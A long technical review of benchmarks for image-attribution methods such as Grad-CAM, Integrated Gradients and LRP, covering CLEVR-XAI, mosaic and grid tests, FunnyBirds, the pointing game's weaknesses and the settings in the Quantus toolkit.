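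To make such overlaps unlikely, evaluators select photographs that the network classifies individually with at least 99% confidence. This doesn't always work. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a grid with two different kinds of dog in opposite corners. The network classifies both correctly when they are shown separately, but in the grid the features of one dog affect the class score for the other. Correctly attributing part of that class score to those features lowers the localisation score.

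Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, use a 2×2 mosaic with two photographs of the class in question and two of other classes. With R for the sum of positive attribution, their score is:

Focus = (R(image 1) + R(image 2)) / R(whole mosaic)

Random attribution would score about 0.5, because the two matching photographs fill half of the mosaic. Arias-Duart and colleagues state their assumption that evidence for a class is more common in images with that label. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) builds on the same idea.

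The score responds to changes in the network. Grad-CAM's maps averaged 0.94 for a trained classifier of cats and dogs, and 0.49 for a randomised version of it. Randomising only the last layer lowered the average to about 0.5. Scores also tend to be higher when the two matching photographs are next to each other, perhaps because attribution spills over the border between them, so Arias-Duart and colleagues place them at random.

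With ResNet-18 and ImageNet photographs, LRP and Grad-CAM both averaged 0.88, while Integrated Gradients reached 0.61 and SmoothGrad 0.58. On CLEVR-XAI, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had scored far higher than Grad-CAM. Several differences between the tests could explain the reversal. A coarse map can land on a whole photograph much more easily than on a small sphere. Arias-Duart and colleagues also used a black reference image for Integrated Gradients, and for SmoothGrad they kept the positive part of the gradient, whereas Arras and colleagues got their best mass accuracy by squaring the gradient.

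### A peacock's eye-spot on an iguana

Arias-Duart and colleagues also use low scores to find biases in a network. In one mosaic of peacocks and common iguanas, Grad-CAM's map for "peacock" partly highlights an iguana's head, around a circular shield on its jowl that resembles the eye-spot on a peacock's feather. This mosaic scores 0.49, while another in which the shield is hardly visible scores 0.82. They conclude that the network has learned to treat the round spot as evidence for a peacock and that the map correctly shows this.

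When SmoothGrad scores about 0.5, however, they conclude that its maps are unreliable. A biased network and a bad map can produce the same score, so this conclusion needs other evidence. SmoothGrad scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on all twelve combinations of network and dataset, while Grad-CAM mostly found the right photographs for the same networks. A biased network would have lowered both methods' scores. The iguana case is more speculative. Covering the shield and checking whether the score for "peacock" falls would be a good way to test it.

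### Cutting the connections

Rao and colleagues remove this ambiguity by changing the network. In DiFull, short for "fully disconnected", each photograph in the grid passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the final classification layers. The class score for the top-left photograph therefore cannot depend on the other three, so any attribution on them is an error.

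The paper describes DiPart as a more natural version. The whole grid passes through the convolutional layers together, but each class score uses only the features at its own photograph's position. Every feature depends on a patch of surrounding pixels, so some information still crosses the borders between photographs. The two versions gave similar results.

In both, the top-left and bottom-right photographs have the same class. A method that highlights everything resembling that class, whether or not the network used it, will highlight both photographs.

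Grad-CAM makes this mistake. Suppose one feature map detects dogs and has the value 1 on the top-left dog, 1 on the bottom-right dog and 0 in the other two cells. The gradient of the top-left score is 1 in the top-left cell and 0 everywhere else, because that score is connected only to that cell. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the four cells, which gives 0.25, and multiplies the whole feature map by that number, so both dogs get 0.25. Gradient × Input multiplies each value by its own gradient, which correctly gives the first dog 1 and the second dog 0. Layer-CAM, which skips the averaging, also avoids the error.

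Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all locations, which is harmless in many ordinary classifiers. A ResNet, for example, averages its last feature maps before it classifies the image, so the gradient is already the same at every location. In CLEVR-XAI's Relation Network, the gradient can vary from object to object depending on the question, and Grad-CAM's averaging discards that variation. Grad-CAM's score of 0.09 on CLEVR-XAI is therefore weak evidence against its maps for a ResNet.

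Integrated Gradients and the other gradient methods score almost perfectly on DiFull, but they can hardly fail, since the gradient is exactly zero wherever there is no connection. Even a gradient map multiplied by random numbers would pass. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull can't evaluate attributions inside the permitted cell, and they treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

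LRP normally passes too, but in a follow-up paper, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) construct a network on which it fails. They add a layer that carries the total activation of the disconnected photographs twice, with opposite signs, so that the copies cancel. If the connected photograph contributes 2 and the others add up to 8, the result is still 2 + 8 − 8 = 2. But the LRP rule that ignores negative contributions splits the score 2 to 8, so 80% of it goes to photographs that have no influence on the output.

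Although nobody would build this network for practical use, it proves that two networks can compute exactly the same function and get very different LRP maps. This LRP rule is also essentially the one that did best on CLEVR-XAI.

Since the correct cell is always in the same place, Rao and colleagues can average the maps over many grids. They sort a method's maps from best to worst localisation score, divide them into six groups and average each group. The groups at both ends are small, with 2% of the maps in the top and bottom groups and 3% in the groups next to them. The aggregate attribution maps therefore show typical best and worst cases without anyone selecting examples. On DiFull, Grad-CAM's aggregate maps are bright in both corners that contain the repeated class. RISE finds the right cell in about half of the grids and produces noise in the rest, because a pixel outside the cell gets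 credit whenever it shares a random mask with pixels inside.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

People usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and Integrated Gradients to the input pixels. Grad-CAM therefore explains only the final steps of the network, which is easier because the features in late layers already represent large, recognisable patterns. To separate the effect of the method from the effect of the layer, Rao and colleagues applied each method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. At the middle and last layers, they treated the feature maps as if they were the input image.

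In the Grid Pointing Game, most of the gradient methods scored close to chance at the input. Grad-CAM did too, and its median score there was below that of a uniform map. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did about as well as Grad-CAM. The 2022 paper found this on two networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, and the follow-up found the same trend on all seven networks it tested.

LRP was the exception, with high scores at every layer, but this again depended on favouring positive contributions. When Rao and colleagues almost eliminated that preference, LRP localised poorly at the input. Their explanation is that ignoring negative contributions preserves the signs from the last layer down to the pixels. The input map then keeps the last layer's good localisation but leaves out part of what the network computed in between.

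Blurring also closes much of the gap. After Rao and colleagues blurred the input-level Integrated Gradients maps with a very wide filter, the method scored higher on VGG19 than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The two methods also succeeded and failed on the same grids more often. The rank correlation between their localisation scores rose from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG19, but only from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet152.

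Ranking Grad-CAM at the last layer above Integrated Gradients at the input therefore compares two layers as much as two methods. Which layer to use depends on the purpose, because a map from the last layer is easier to read but omits most of the network.

### Birds with removable parts

Grids can show which photograph matters but not which part of it. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) addresses this with cartoon-like 3D birds made of five parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The parts come in several versions, giving 2,592 possible combinations, 50 of which serve as the classes. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images.

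Because they render the birds themselves, Hesse and colleagues can remove a beak cleanly instead of covering it with a grey square. They also removed random parts from half of the training images, so a bird without a beak is nothing unusual for the network. To find out how important each part is, they remove it and record how far the class score drops. They then compare these drops with the attribution on each part:

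single deletion score = ½ + ½ × (average rank correlation between attribution and drop)

A score of 0.5 means no relation on average, and 1 means that the attribution always puts the parts in the right order. Four of the methods scored as follows on three image classifiers:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
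| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The highest of these scores, 0.79, corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.58. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the methods tend to find the important areas but can't reliably estimate how important each one is.

The ranking of the methods depends on the network. Integrated Gradients ranks first on ResNet-50 and third on VGG16 and ViT-B/16. But the gaps between methods on ResNet-50 are too small to mean much, because training that network a second time changed Integrated Gradients' score by 0.022. The larger gaps on the other two networks are more credible.

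Another of their tests uses maps for two wrong classes, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. For each class, a good method should highlight the parts that class shares with the bird. Guessing would score 0.5. Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on VGG16, 0.78 on ResNet-50 and 0.48 on ViT-B/16, while Integrated Gradients scored above 0.9 on all three.

FunnyBirds measures some of what CLEVR-XAI assumes, including whether networks ignore the background. Hesse and colleagues removed the background objects one at a time, and for these three networks the class score dropped by less than 5% in at least 99% of cases, showing that they mostly ignore the background.

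The measured importance of a part is still a simplification. Suppose the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a bird. Removing either leaves the network's score unchanged because the other is still there, so both count as unimportant even if the network uses both. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their importance measure treats each part as if the network processed it separately. Attribution maps have the same limitation, since they give each part a single number.

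### From artificial images to photographs

Hesse and colleagues also tried real background images and textured body parts. Their results hardly changed, because the networks learned to ignore the additions. This is reassuring about the cartoon style, but results may still differ for photographs. The background in FunnyBirds contains no clue to the class, whereas grass in a photograph can help a network identify a cow.

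Hesse and colleagues argue that their findings appear to translate well to real data, partly because some match earlier research. One example is ProtoPNet, a network that explains its decisions by showing similar patches from training images. Of 1,000 patches they examined, only 510 showed the same body part as the patch they supposedly resembled. An earlier study with human participants had reached a similar conclusion. This is decent evidence that FunnyBirds can expose a real weakness in a method, but it doesn't show that methods would rank the same on photographs.

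The rankings don't even carry over from one artificial test to another. Grad-CAM is last on CLEVR-XAI and among the best on mosaics, and its position on FunnyBirds depends on the network. Knowing why a method fails is more useful, because someone explaining a particular network can check whether the same properties cause trouble there. Integrated Gradients always gives zero to pixels that match the reference, and Grad-CAM always averages gradients across locations. This averaging is a concern if the network treats locations differently, but not if it averages its last feature maps anyway.

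Hesse and colleagues recommend using FunnyBirds alongside tests on natural images, and name Quantus as one source of such tests.

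## Does a high localisation score show that the explanation is right?

A localisation score can show this only if the model relied on the marked object. Rendered scenes with an empty background come close to guaranteeing that it did. Ordinary photographs don't, and the main objection to localisation scores starts from this difference:

1. A correct attribution map places attribution where the model's evidence was.
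2. A localisation score goes up when more of the attribution lies on the marked object, wherever the evidence was.
3. In an ordinary photograph, some of the evidence may lie outside the object.
4. The score can therefore rank a wrong map above a correct one.

Suppose a cow fills 30% of a photograph, and 20% of the network's evidence for "cow" comes from the animal and 80% from the grass. A faithful map would have a mass accuracy of 0.20, which is below the 0.30 expected from a random map. A map that highlighted only the cow, regardless of what the network used, would score 1.

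More generally, let e be the share of the model's evidence that lies on the object, and let m, the localisation score, be the share of the map's attribution that lies there. The map misstates the object's share by |m − e|. Raising the score reduces this error until m reaches e, then increases it. Someone who tests methods on photographs doesn't know e, and so can't tell whether a higher score means a smaller or a larger error. Even a map with m = e can be wrong, since it might highlight the cow's legs when the network used the head.

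### Evidence outside the object

The objection matters most if e is often well below 1. In 2020, Arras and colleagues cited classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and others that found a "herd of sheep" in a lush, hilly landscape with no sheep. They concluded that localisation tests are unreliable for classifiers of natural photographs.

More recent work has found the same risk in medical images. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour. Their dataset has 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, and radiologists outlined each tumour. Earlier research had shown that a model can predict tumour type in this dataset from cues other than the tumour itself, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. The network was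 right 94% of the time, yet Grad-CAM's highest value lay inside the tumour in only 27% of the images, and only 11% of the attribution fell inside it.

We would expect these low scores if the network relied on other cues, but they don't prove that it did, because the maps may be too coarse. Akter and colleagues' network classified 95% of pituitary tumours correctly, but Grad-CAM's peak hit the tumour in 7% of cases. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap on another set of brain scans. Its network recognised pituitary tumours almost perfectly, but Grad-CAM's peak hit 1.3% of them.

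On those scans, a pituitary tumour covers 1.4% of the image on average, slightly less than one cell of the network's final 8 by 8 grid. The peak of a stretched map lies at the centre of a cell, so a small tumour can fit between two possible peaks. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues added a layer with a 30 by 30 grid to their own attribution method, its hit rate on these tumours rose from 7% to 28%. The network had not changed, so low resolution must have caused many of the misses.

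The same scans may also contain an example of the objection. Gliomas and meningiomas, the other two types, cover similar areas. With Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method, meningiomas received a median of 4.2 times the attribution expected for their size, and gliomas only 1.7 times. Meningiomas have sharp edges, so the evidence should mostly lie within the outline. Gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling beyond the outline. If the classifier uses the swelling, a faithful map will highlight it and score worse. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues infer this from the anatomy, so it is still a hypothesis about the network.

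A tightly focused map can also leave out evidence that the network uses. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares two attribution methods on a classifier of hand signs. Grad-CAM++ closely highlights the fingers, while Grad-CAM highlights the whole hand and a little of the area around it. When the researchers masked everything except the region that Grad-CAM++ highlighted, the network's confidence fell by 97% on average. They conclude that the network uses context that the sharper maps omit. A localisation test with boxes around the fingers would probably have favoured Grad-CAM++. However, the masking test penalises any compact map, because it leaves the network with very little of the picture.

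### Replies to the objection

Using controlled data such as CLEVR-XAI or FunnyBirds largely answers the objection for those images, but not for photographs, where attribution methods may rank differently.

Another reply is to score only the images that the network classifies correctly. This removes cases in which the network mistook something else for the object, as with the yellow ball in CLEVR-XAI, but it helps much less when the network relies on context. A network that recognises cows by the grass will classify every cow in a meadow correctly and get cows on beaches wrong, so the filter keeps the meadow images and removes the beach ones. Filtering can therefore leave a set of images in which context is an even better clue than before.

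A third reply is that the score is a rough proxy. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) accepts that a peak outside the box may be the most insightful result, since it can show that the classifier uses the background. But existing methods score highly in the pointing game, which the paper takes as a sign that classifiers largely base their decisions on the objects. It concludes that a useful new method should score about as well.

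This is a reasonable argument for rejecting a method that scores near the random floor on a network where others score far above it. It is a much weaker argument for preferring a method that scores 0.90 to one that scores 0.85, because the true share of evidence on the object might be 0.85.

The argument also assumes that the high scores depend on what the network learned, which may not be true. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested eight existing methods on brain scans, Layer-CAM had the highest pointing game score of the eight, at 31%. Yet its maps hardly changed when the researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random ones.

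If localisation were a good proxy for faithfulness, improving one should usually improve the other. Akter and colleagues tested this by retraining their network with an added penalty for differences between the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped scan and the original scan's map, flipped or cropped in the same way. They did not use the tumour outlines in training. The pointing game score rose from 27% to 36%, and mass accuracy from 11% to 18%.

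Three faithfulness tests remove or restore the highlighted areas and record the class probability. One score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, another worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and the third stayed at 0.57. Neither change is larger than the typical variation across the five data splits, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small gain in faithfulness.

Retraining also produced a different network, which may rely on the tumour more than the original did. If so, the higher localisation scores would reflect a real change in the network, even if the maps were no more faithful than before. Akter and colleagues recommend measuring localisation and faithfulness separately and reporting any disagreement, which seems right to me.

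### Pointing at the centre

A map that always peaks in the middle of the image contains no information about the network, but it scores well in the pointing game. Zhang and colleagues included this control in their original 2016 tests, and Arras and colleagues also mention that it scores well.

One reason is that photographers tend to put interesting objects in the middle. *Vanishing point attracts gaze in free-viewing and visual search tasks* (2015), a study of eye movements, calls this photographer bias. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) notes that important objects in ImageNet photographs are likely to be near the centre.

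Geometry is another reason. A box that covers more than half of an image must be more than half as wide and more than half as high as the image, so it contains the centre wherever it is placed.

Smaller boxes are also more likely to contain the centre of the image than a random pixel. If a box with 40% of the image's width and 40% of its height is placed at random, its left edge can be anywhere from 0 to 0.6 of the way across. The box spans the middle if that edge is between 0.1 and 0.5, which has a probability of 2/3. The same is true vertically, so the box contains the centre 44% of the time (2/3 × 2/3), but a random pixel only 16% of the time.

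The random floor can therefore greatly underestimate how well a map could score without using the network. A centre point is a more demanding control, and on the videos that Trędowicz and colleagues used, it tied with Integrated Gradients at 0.70. A faithfulness test on the same dataset separated the two. The researchers restored the highlighted regions first in one run, removed them first in another, and compared the average class scores. The difference was 0.205 for Integrated Gradients and 0.101 for the centre control, so the Integrated Gradients maps contained information about the network that the pointing game did not detect.

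Zhang and colleagues also report scores on a more difficult subset of their photographs. *There and Back Again* (2020) describes these as images in which the target objects cover less than a quarter of the picture and at least one object of another class is present. A box this small can't exceed half the image in both width and height, so it may not contain the centre. The method also has to choose between different objects. Photographer bias may still raise the centre point's score, but by much less than on the full set.

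### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Large boxes cause similar problems in a recent benchmark. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers and scored the maps with Quantus 0.6. They used the same 1,000 images throughout, taken from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object masks.

Six of the methods are based on gradients, two are Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, and three are perturbation methods (occlusion, RISE and LIME). The other two use a transformer's attention, the mechanism that passes information between patches of an image. These two work on only one of the eight networks, so there are 90 combinations of method and network.

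ResNet-50 is a conventional convolutional network, and the other seven use attention in different ways. In ViT-B/16, every patch can use information from every other patch. Swin-B restricts this exchange to small windows, and MobileViT-v2 combines attention with convolution. The two EfficientViT networks use linear attention, which takes less computation than standard attention but still passes information across the whole image.

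Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every map and rescaled it from 0 to 1. They explained the class the network predicted, so a wrong prediction could lower the score of a correct map.

The pointing game used a box drawn around each mask. These boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so choosing pixels at random should score 0.59, and a random control scored 0.61. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable methods scored at least 0.92. Grad-CAM scored 1.00 on three other networks.

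For six of the methods, they also computed mass accuracy on the exact masks, where the random floor is 0.18. The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, the variance-based version of SmoothGrad:

| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing game (box) | VarGrad, pointing game (box) | Grad-CAM, mass accuracy (mask) | VarGrad, mass accuracy (mask) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
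| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Random floor | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM's three perfect scores fall to 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55. However, the target shrank from a box to a mask at the same time as the score began to depend on the whole map instead of one pixel.

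The mask scores are also better than they look. They are about three times the random floor, whereas a perfect pointing game score is 1.7 times its floor. Grad-CAM's map for most of these networks has 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, so it can't follow an object's outline closely. Some attribution would fall outside the object even if Grad-CAM had found the right cells.

The perfect scores show that the pointing game has saturated. Once a method hits every box, the score can't distinguish it from a more precise method. Scores are also close together, to some extent, in Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' results on PASCAL VOC 2012, where the boxes cover 44% of the image on average and eight of the ten methods score between 85% and 95%.

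Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent dominance was largely an artefact of using boxes, but their figures only partly support this. VarGrad matches or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks with masks, but it already did so on four with boxes. The additional network is MobileViT-v2, where Grad-CAM's lead becomes a tie.

### Grad-CAM and linear attention

Grad-CAM does badly on the EfficientViT networks by both scores. On the larger one, EfficientViT-B2, its peak falls inside the box less often than a randomly chosen pixel would.

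Grad-CAM would be correct to highlight the background if these networks relied on it, but the results of two other methods make it more likely that Grad-CAM is wrong. VarGrad puts more than half of its attribution on the object for both networks, and SmoothGrad scores 0.92 on both in the pointing game. If most of the evidence were in the background, these methods should have done worse too, unless they highlight conspicuous objects regardless of the network.

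Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure to the way linear attention spreads information across the image. In 20 images, they found that feature strength varied about half as much from cell to cell in EfficientViT as in Swin-B. When the feature map is that flat, Grad-CAM can produce a sharp peak in the wrong place. This may be part of the explanation, but ViT-B/16 also spreads information across the whole image, and Grad-CAM scores 0.93 on that network. They applied Grad-CAM at only one standard layer per network, and an earlier layer might have given a better map.

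### A ranking for each network

Tests on one network may not be enough to choose an attribution method for another, because the methods' rankings vary between networks. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each network by their pointing game scores and compared the rankings for every pair of networks. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48). Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was only 0.17.

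Some of this disagreement probably comes from saturation. On ResNet-50, eight methods score between 0.92 and 0.98, so a difference of ten images in 1,000 can change their order. But noise of this kind can't explain why Grad-CAM falls from joint first on ResNet-50 to last on EfficientViT-B2.

SmoothGrad had the best average rank across the eight networks, at 2.9 out of 11, but a statistical test distinguished it only from the plain gradient and Gradient × Input. The data can't support a detailed ranking of the other methods.

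The benchmark has other limits. Nishankar and colleagues used a single random seed, although several methods use random noise or masks. The networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and most designs appear only once, so the effects of architecture and size are mixed. For example, Grad-CAM's scores of 0.70 and 0.55 on the two EfficientViT networks may differ partly because one network is larger. The researchers acknowledge this and draw conclusions only about the direction of the failures.

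The published pointing game scores for PVT-v2-B2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 may come from far fewer images than the stated 1,000. All 33 scores have an even second decimal, such as 0.84 or 0.70. A test on 50 images can only give scores like these, while a test on 1,000 should give an odd second decimal about half of the time. With 50 images, Grad-CAM's 0.70 on EfficientViT-B1 would have a margin of error of about 0.13, so it might be no better than the random floor.

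### Ranking models with the same score

Evaluators can also use localisation scores to compare models instead of attribution methods. They apply one attribution method to several models and check which model's attribution falls in the right place. To interpret the result, they have to assume that the method works equally well on all the models.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compares concept bottleneck models in this way. These models first predict human-named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the class from them. This makes their decisions easier to follow, but only if the "wing" concept responds to the wing. For each concept, Alshami and colleagues measure how much of the positive attribution falls on the relevant part of the object.

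The experiments covered six models on three datasets, with three training runs for each. Most of the models predicted at least 95% of the concepts correctly. But with Grad-CAM, the share of attribution on the right part was only 0.26 to 0.40 on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. On Pascal-Part, which marks smaller parts of objects, it was 0.06 to 0.07. Random attribution would also score lower on these smaller parts.

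The researchers then repeated the test with two other attribution methods, Guided Grad-CAM and Gradient × Input. On CUB, a model called MCBM came last with Grad-CAM and with Guided Grad-CAM, but tied for first with Gradient × Input. For each dataset, they compared the three rankings of the models in pairs and averaged the Spearman correlations:

| Dataset | Mean correlation between rankings | Range across the three pairs |
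|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.54 |
| PartImageNet | 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.77 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.94 |

These correlations are imprecise because each is based on only six models. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. Only one of the nine does, the 0.94 between Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM on Pascal-Part. Those two methods are bound to have a lot in common, since Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM's map by Guided Backpropagation's. Some of the models are also almost tied. With Gradient × Input, all six score between 0.048 and 0.059 on Pascal-Part, so tiny differences determine their order.

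All three attribution methods give lower scores on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part than on CUB, but which model scores best at localising its concepts depends on the method. Someone who had run only Gradient × Input on CUB could have recommended the model that the other two methods rank last.

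## What is Quantus, and what does it measure?

Nishankar and colleagues used the Quantus toolkit for the pointing game, so they did not have to write their own code. The user supplies a network, some inputs and the attribution maps, and Quantus computes the scores. It has no standard set of images or networks and no leaderboard, so "Quantus scores" in two papers may come from quite different tests.

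Eight researchers, most of them at the Technical University of Berlin and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, submitted a paper on Quantus in February 2022, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in January 2023. Hedström and colleagues complained that researchers kept inventing new tests for explanations, with different settings and ways of preparing the maps, and therefore reached conflicting results. They also feared that one-sided tests would damage the field's credibility.

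Hedström and colleagues compared Quantus with three toolkits for producing explanations. Quantus had 27 metrics, Captum and AIX360 had two each, and TorchRay had one. By the end of 2023, the team had listed uses of Quantus in climate science, medical imaging and remote sensing. But sharing code removes only one source of conflicting results, because users still choose the data, the network and the settings.

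### Six categories of metrics

Hedström and colleagues sort the metrics by the property each is meant to measure. The table below gives their general rule for reading the scores, together with the number of metrics in the 2023 paper and in the current release, Quantus 0.6.0.

| Category | Question | Better score | 2023 paper | Version 0.6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Do the features with high attribution affect the output most? | Higher | 9 | 12 |
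| Robustness | Does the map stay similar when the input changes slightly? | Lower | 4 | 8 |
| Localisation | Does the attribution lie on the marked region? | Higher | 6 | 7 |
| Complexity | Does the map use only a few features? | Lower | 3 | 3 |
| Randomisation | Does the map change when the network's parameters or the explained class change? | Higher | 2 | 4 |
| Axiomatic | Does the map satisfy a stated mathematical property, such as completeness? | Higher | 3 | 3 |
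| Total | | | 27 | 37 |

Robustness scores usually measure how much the map changes, so lower is better. In other categories too, some metrics depart from their category's usual direction. Pixel-Flipping, a faithfulness metric, removes the pixels with the highest attribution first and records the class probability. A faster fall gives a lower score, which is better. Sparseness, a complexity metric, uses the Gini index, which rises as attribution becomes more concentrated, so higher is better. Anyone who averages scores within a category needs to check each metric's direction first.

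The total of 37 metrics also overstates the number of independent tests. Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity both measure how much a map changes when the input changes slightly, and differ only in whether they use the largest change or the average. Three of the four randomisation metrics are versions of the same test. A method that does well on most of the metrics may therefore have passed some tests several times.

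### From a network to a score

Quantus' *Getting Started* demonstrates an evaluation on images of handwritten digits, using a small network called LeNet that comes with the library. It has five steps:

1. Load the network.
2. Load a batch of images and their class labels. The label determines which class score the metric tracks.
3. Compute an attribution map for each image. Users can bring their own maps or use Quantus' `explain` function, which calls other libraries.
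4. Create a metric object and choose its settings.
5. Apply the metric object to the network, images, labels and maps. It returns a result for each image.

For Pixel-Flipping, the last two steps could look like this:

```python
metric = quantus.PixelFlipping(features_in_step=224, perturb_baseline="mean")
scores = metric(model=network, x_batch=images, y_batch=labels, a_batch=maps)
```

On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this removes 224 pixels at a time until none are left. For each image, the result is a list of 224 probabilities, and an optional setting reduces the list to the area under its curve.

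Localisation metrics also need the object masks. Robustness metrics need a function that computes attribution maps, because they alter the image and then recompute its map. For larger comparisons, `quantus.evaluate` runs several metrics on several attribution methods and averages the results.

The ImageNet tutorial for Quantus shows how much the choice of metric matters, even within one category. In a saved run from December 2022, it scores Integrated Gradients maps for ResNet-18 on three faithfulness metrics. Faithfulness Correlation averages −0.02 over 20 results. Faithfulness Estimate, another correlation, is negative in 19 of 20 cases. Monotonicity is a pass-or-fail test, and all 20 results are passes. Users who ran only one of these metrics could conclude that the maps were unrelated to the network's behaviour, mostly backwards or flawless, depending on which one they chose.

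These scores may not mean much in any case, because the tutorial's labels seem to be wrong. In another of the tutorial's tests, covering up to ten patches of a photograph changed the class probability by less than 0.001 for every photograph but one, and often by less than a millionth, probably because the network gave most of the labelled classes almost no probability to begin with. Quantus computes scores even when the labels are wrong, so users should check that the labels are the classes they want to explain.

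### Settings that change the score

Quantus' *User guidelines* name three choices that usually affect the results significantly: how to alter the input, whether and how to normalise the map, and whether to keep the signs of the attributions.

Keeping or dropping the sign of the attributions can change the order in which a metric removes pixels. If one pixel has an attribution of −5 and all others lie between 0 and 4, Quantus removes that pixel last in Pixel-Flipping by default, but first if it uses absolute values.

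Normalisation affects the scores of some metrics but not others. By default, Pixel-Flipping divides each map by its largest absolute value, which keeps the pixels in the same order and so doesn't affect the score. Infidelity compares the size of the attributions with the size of the change in the output, so rescaling the map can change the score considerably, and Quantus leaves normalisation off by default for this metric.

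Quantus offers black, white, the mean and two random options as baseline values for replacing pixels. Pixel-Flipping uses black by default, while IROF, which removes whole superpixels, uses the mean. Two faithfulness scores can therefore differ partly because the metrics replace pixels with different values.

Hedström and colleagues compare four attribution methods in an ImageNet example: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, GradientShap (a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values) and FusionGrad, which adds noise to both the image and the network's parameters. The maps alone don't show which method is best, so they score the methods on several criteria. When they repeat a faithfulness test with a different baseline (the values that replace removed pixels), the ranking of the methods changes.

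If a network recognises a penguin by its black back, painting those pixels black changes almost nothing, so a map that correctly highlights the back gets a poor score. The same map could do well if the pixels were painted white instead. Two of the Quantus researchers helped invent FusionGrad, so they deserve credit for showing how much the ranking depends on this setting.

The score also depends on how much of the image is removed. Pixel-Flipping removes one pixel at a time by default, which would take 50,176 steps on a 224 by 224 photograph, so users often choose larger steps. Quantus's version of Region Perturbation removes 100 patches of 8 by 8 pixels by default. These cover at most 13% of such a photograph, so the score reflects only the top of the ranking.

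Several metrics also depend on random samples. For Faithfulness Correlation, Nishankar and colleagues reduced the number of samples per image from the default of 100 to 20 because they had many combinations of method and network to test. When the true correlation is close to zero, using fewer samples raises the typical error for a single image from about 0.10 to 0.23. Averaging over 1,000 images removes most of that noise.

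Max-Sensitivity reports the largest change in the map among several slightly altered copies of the image, so averaging doesn't help. Nishankar and colleagues used three copies, while an example in Quantus' documentation uses ten. The largest of ten changes tends to exceed the largest of three, so a method will usually look more robust with three copies.

Quantus prints a warning whenever a user creates a metric object. For Faithfulness Correlation, it lists the baseline value, the number of pixels replaced at once and the number of samples as settings likely to affect the score. According to the warning, normalising the attribution map or taking absolute values can also distort the information in it. *Getting Started* explains how to turn the warnings off for repeated evaluations, so people running large benchmarks may be the least likely to see them.

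The *User guidelines* also recommend scoring a random map as a control and state that no single metric is enough to judge an attribution method. They accept the main objection to localisation scores, which is that the network may not have used the object.

### One metric name, two tests

Two papers from 2026 report pointing game scores from Quantus but use different settings. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which presents attribution methods that split a network into simpler functions, keeps the signs of the attributions and uses exact masks. Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values and used bounding boxes. Either difference can change whether a map scores a hit, for example when its strongest attribution is negative and lies just outside the mask.

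*Hidden Monotonicity* also uses Quantus scores on a separate set of validation images to choose each method's layer and formula, including whether to take absolute values. It tunes the competing methods the same way, which makes the comparison fairer. The final scores still reflect tuning for these metrics, so someone using the standard settings may get worse results.

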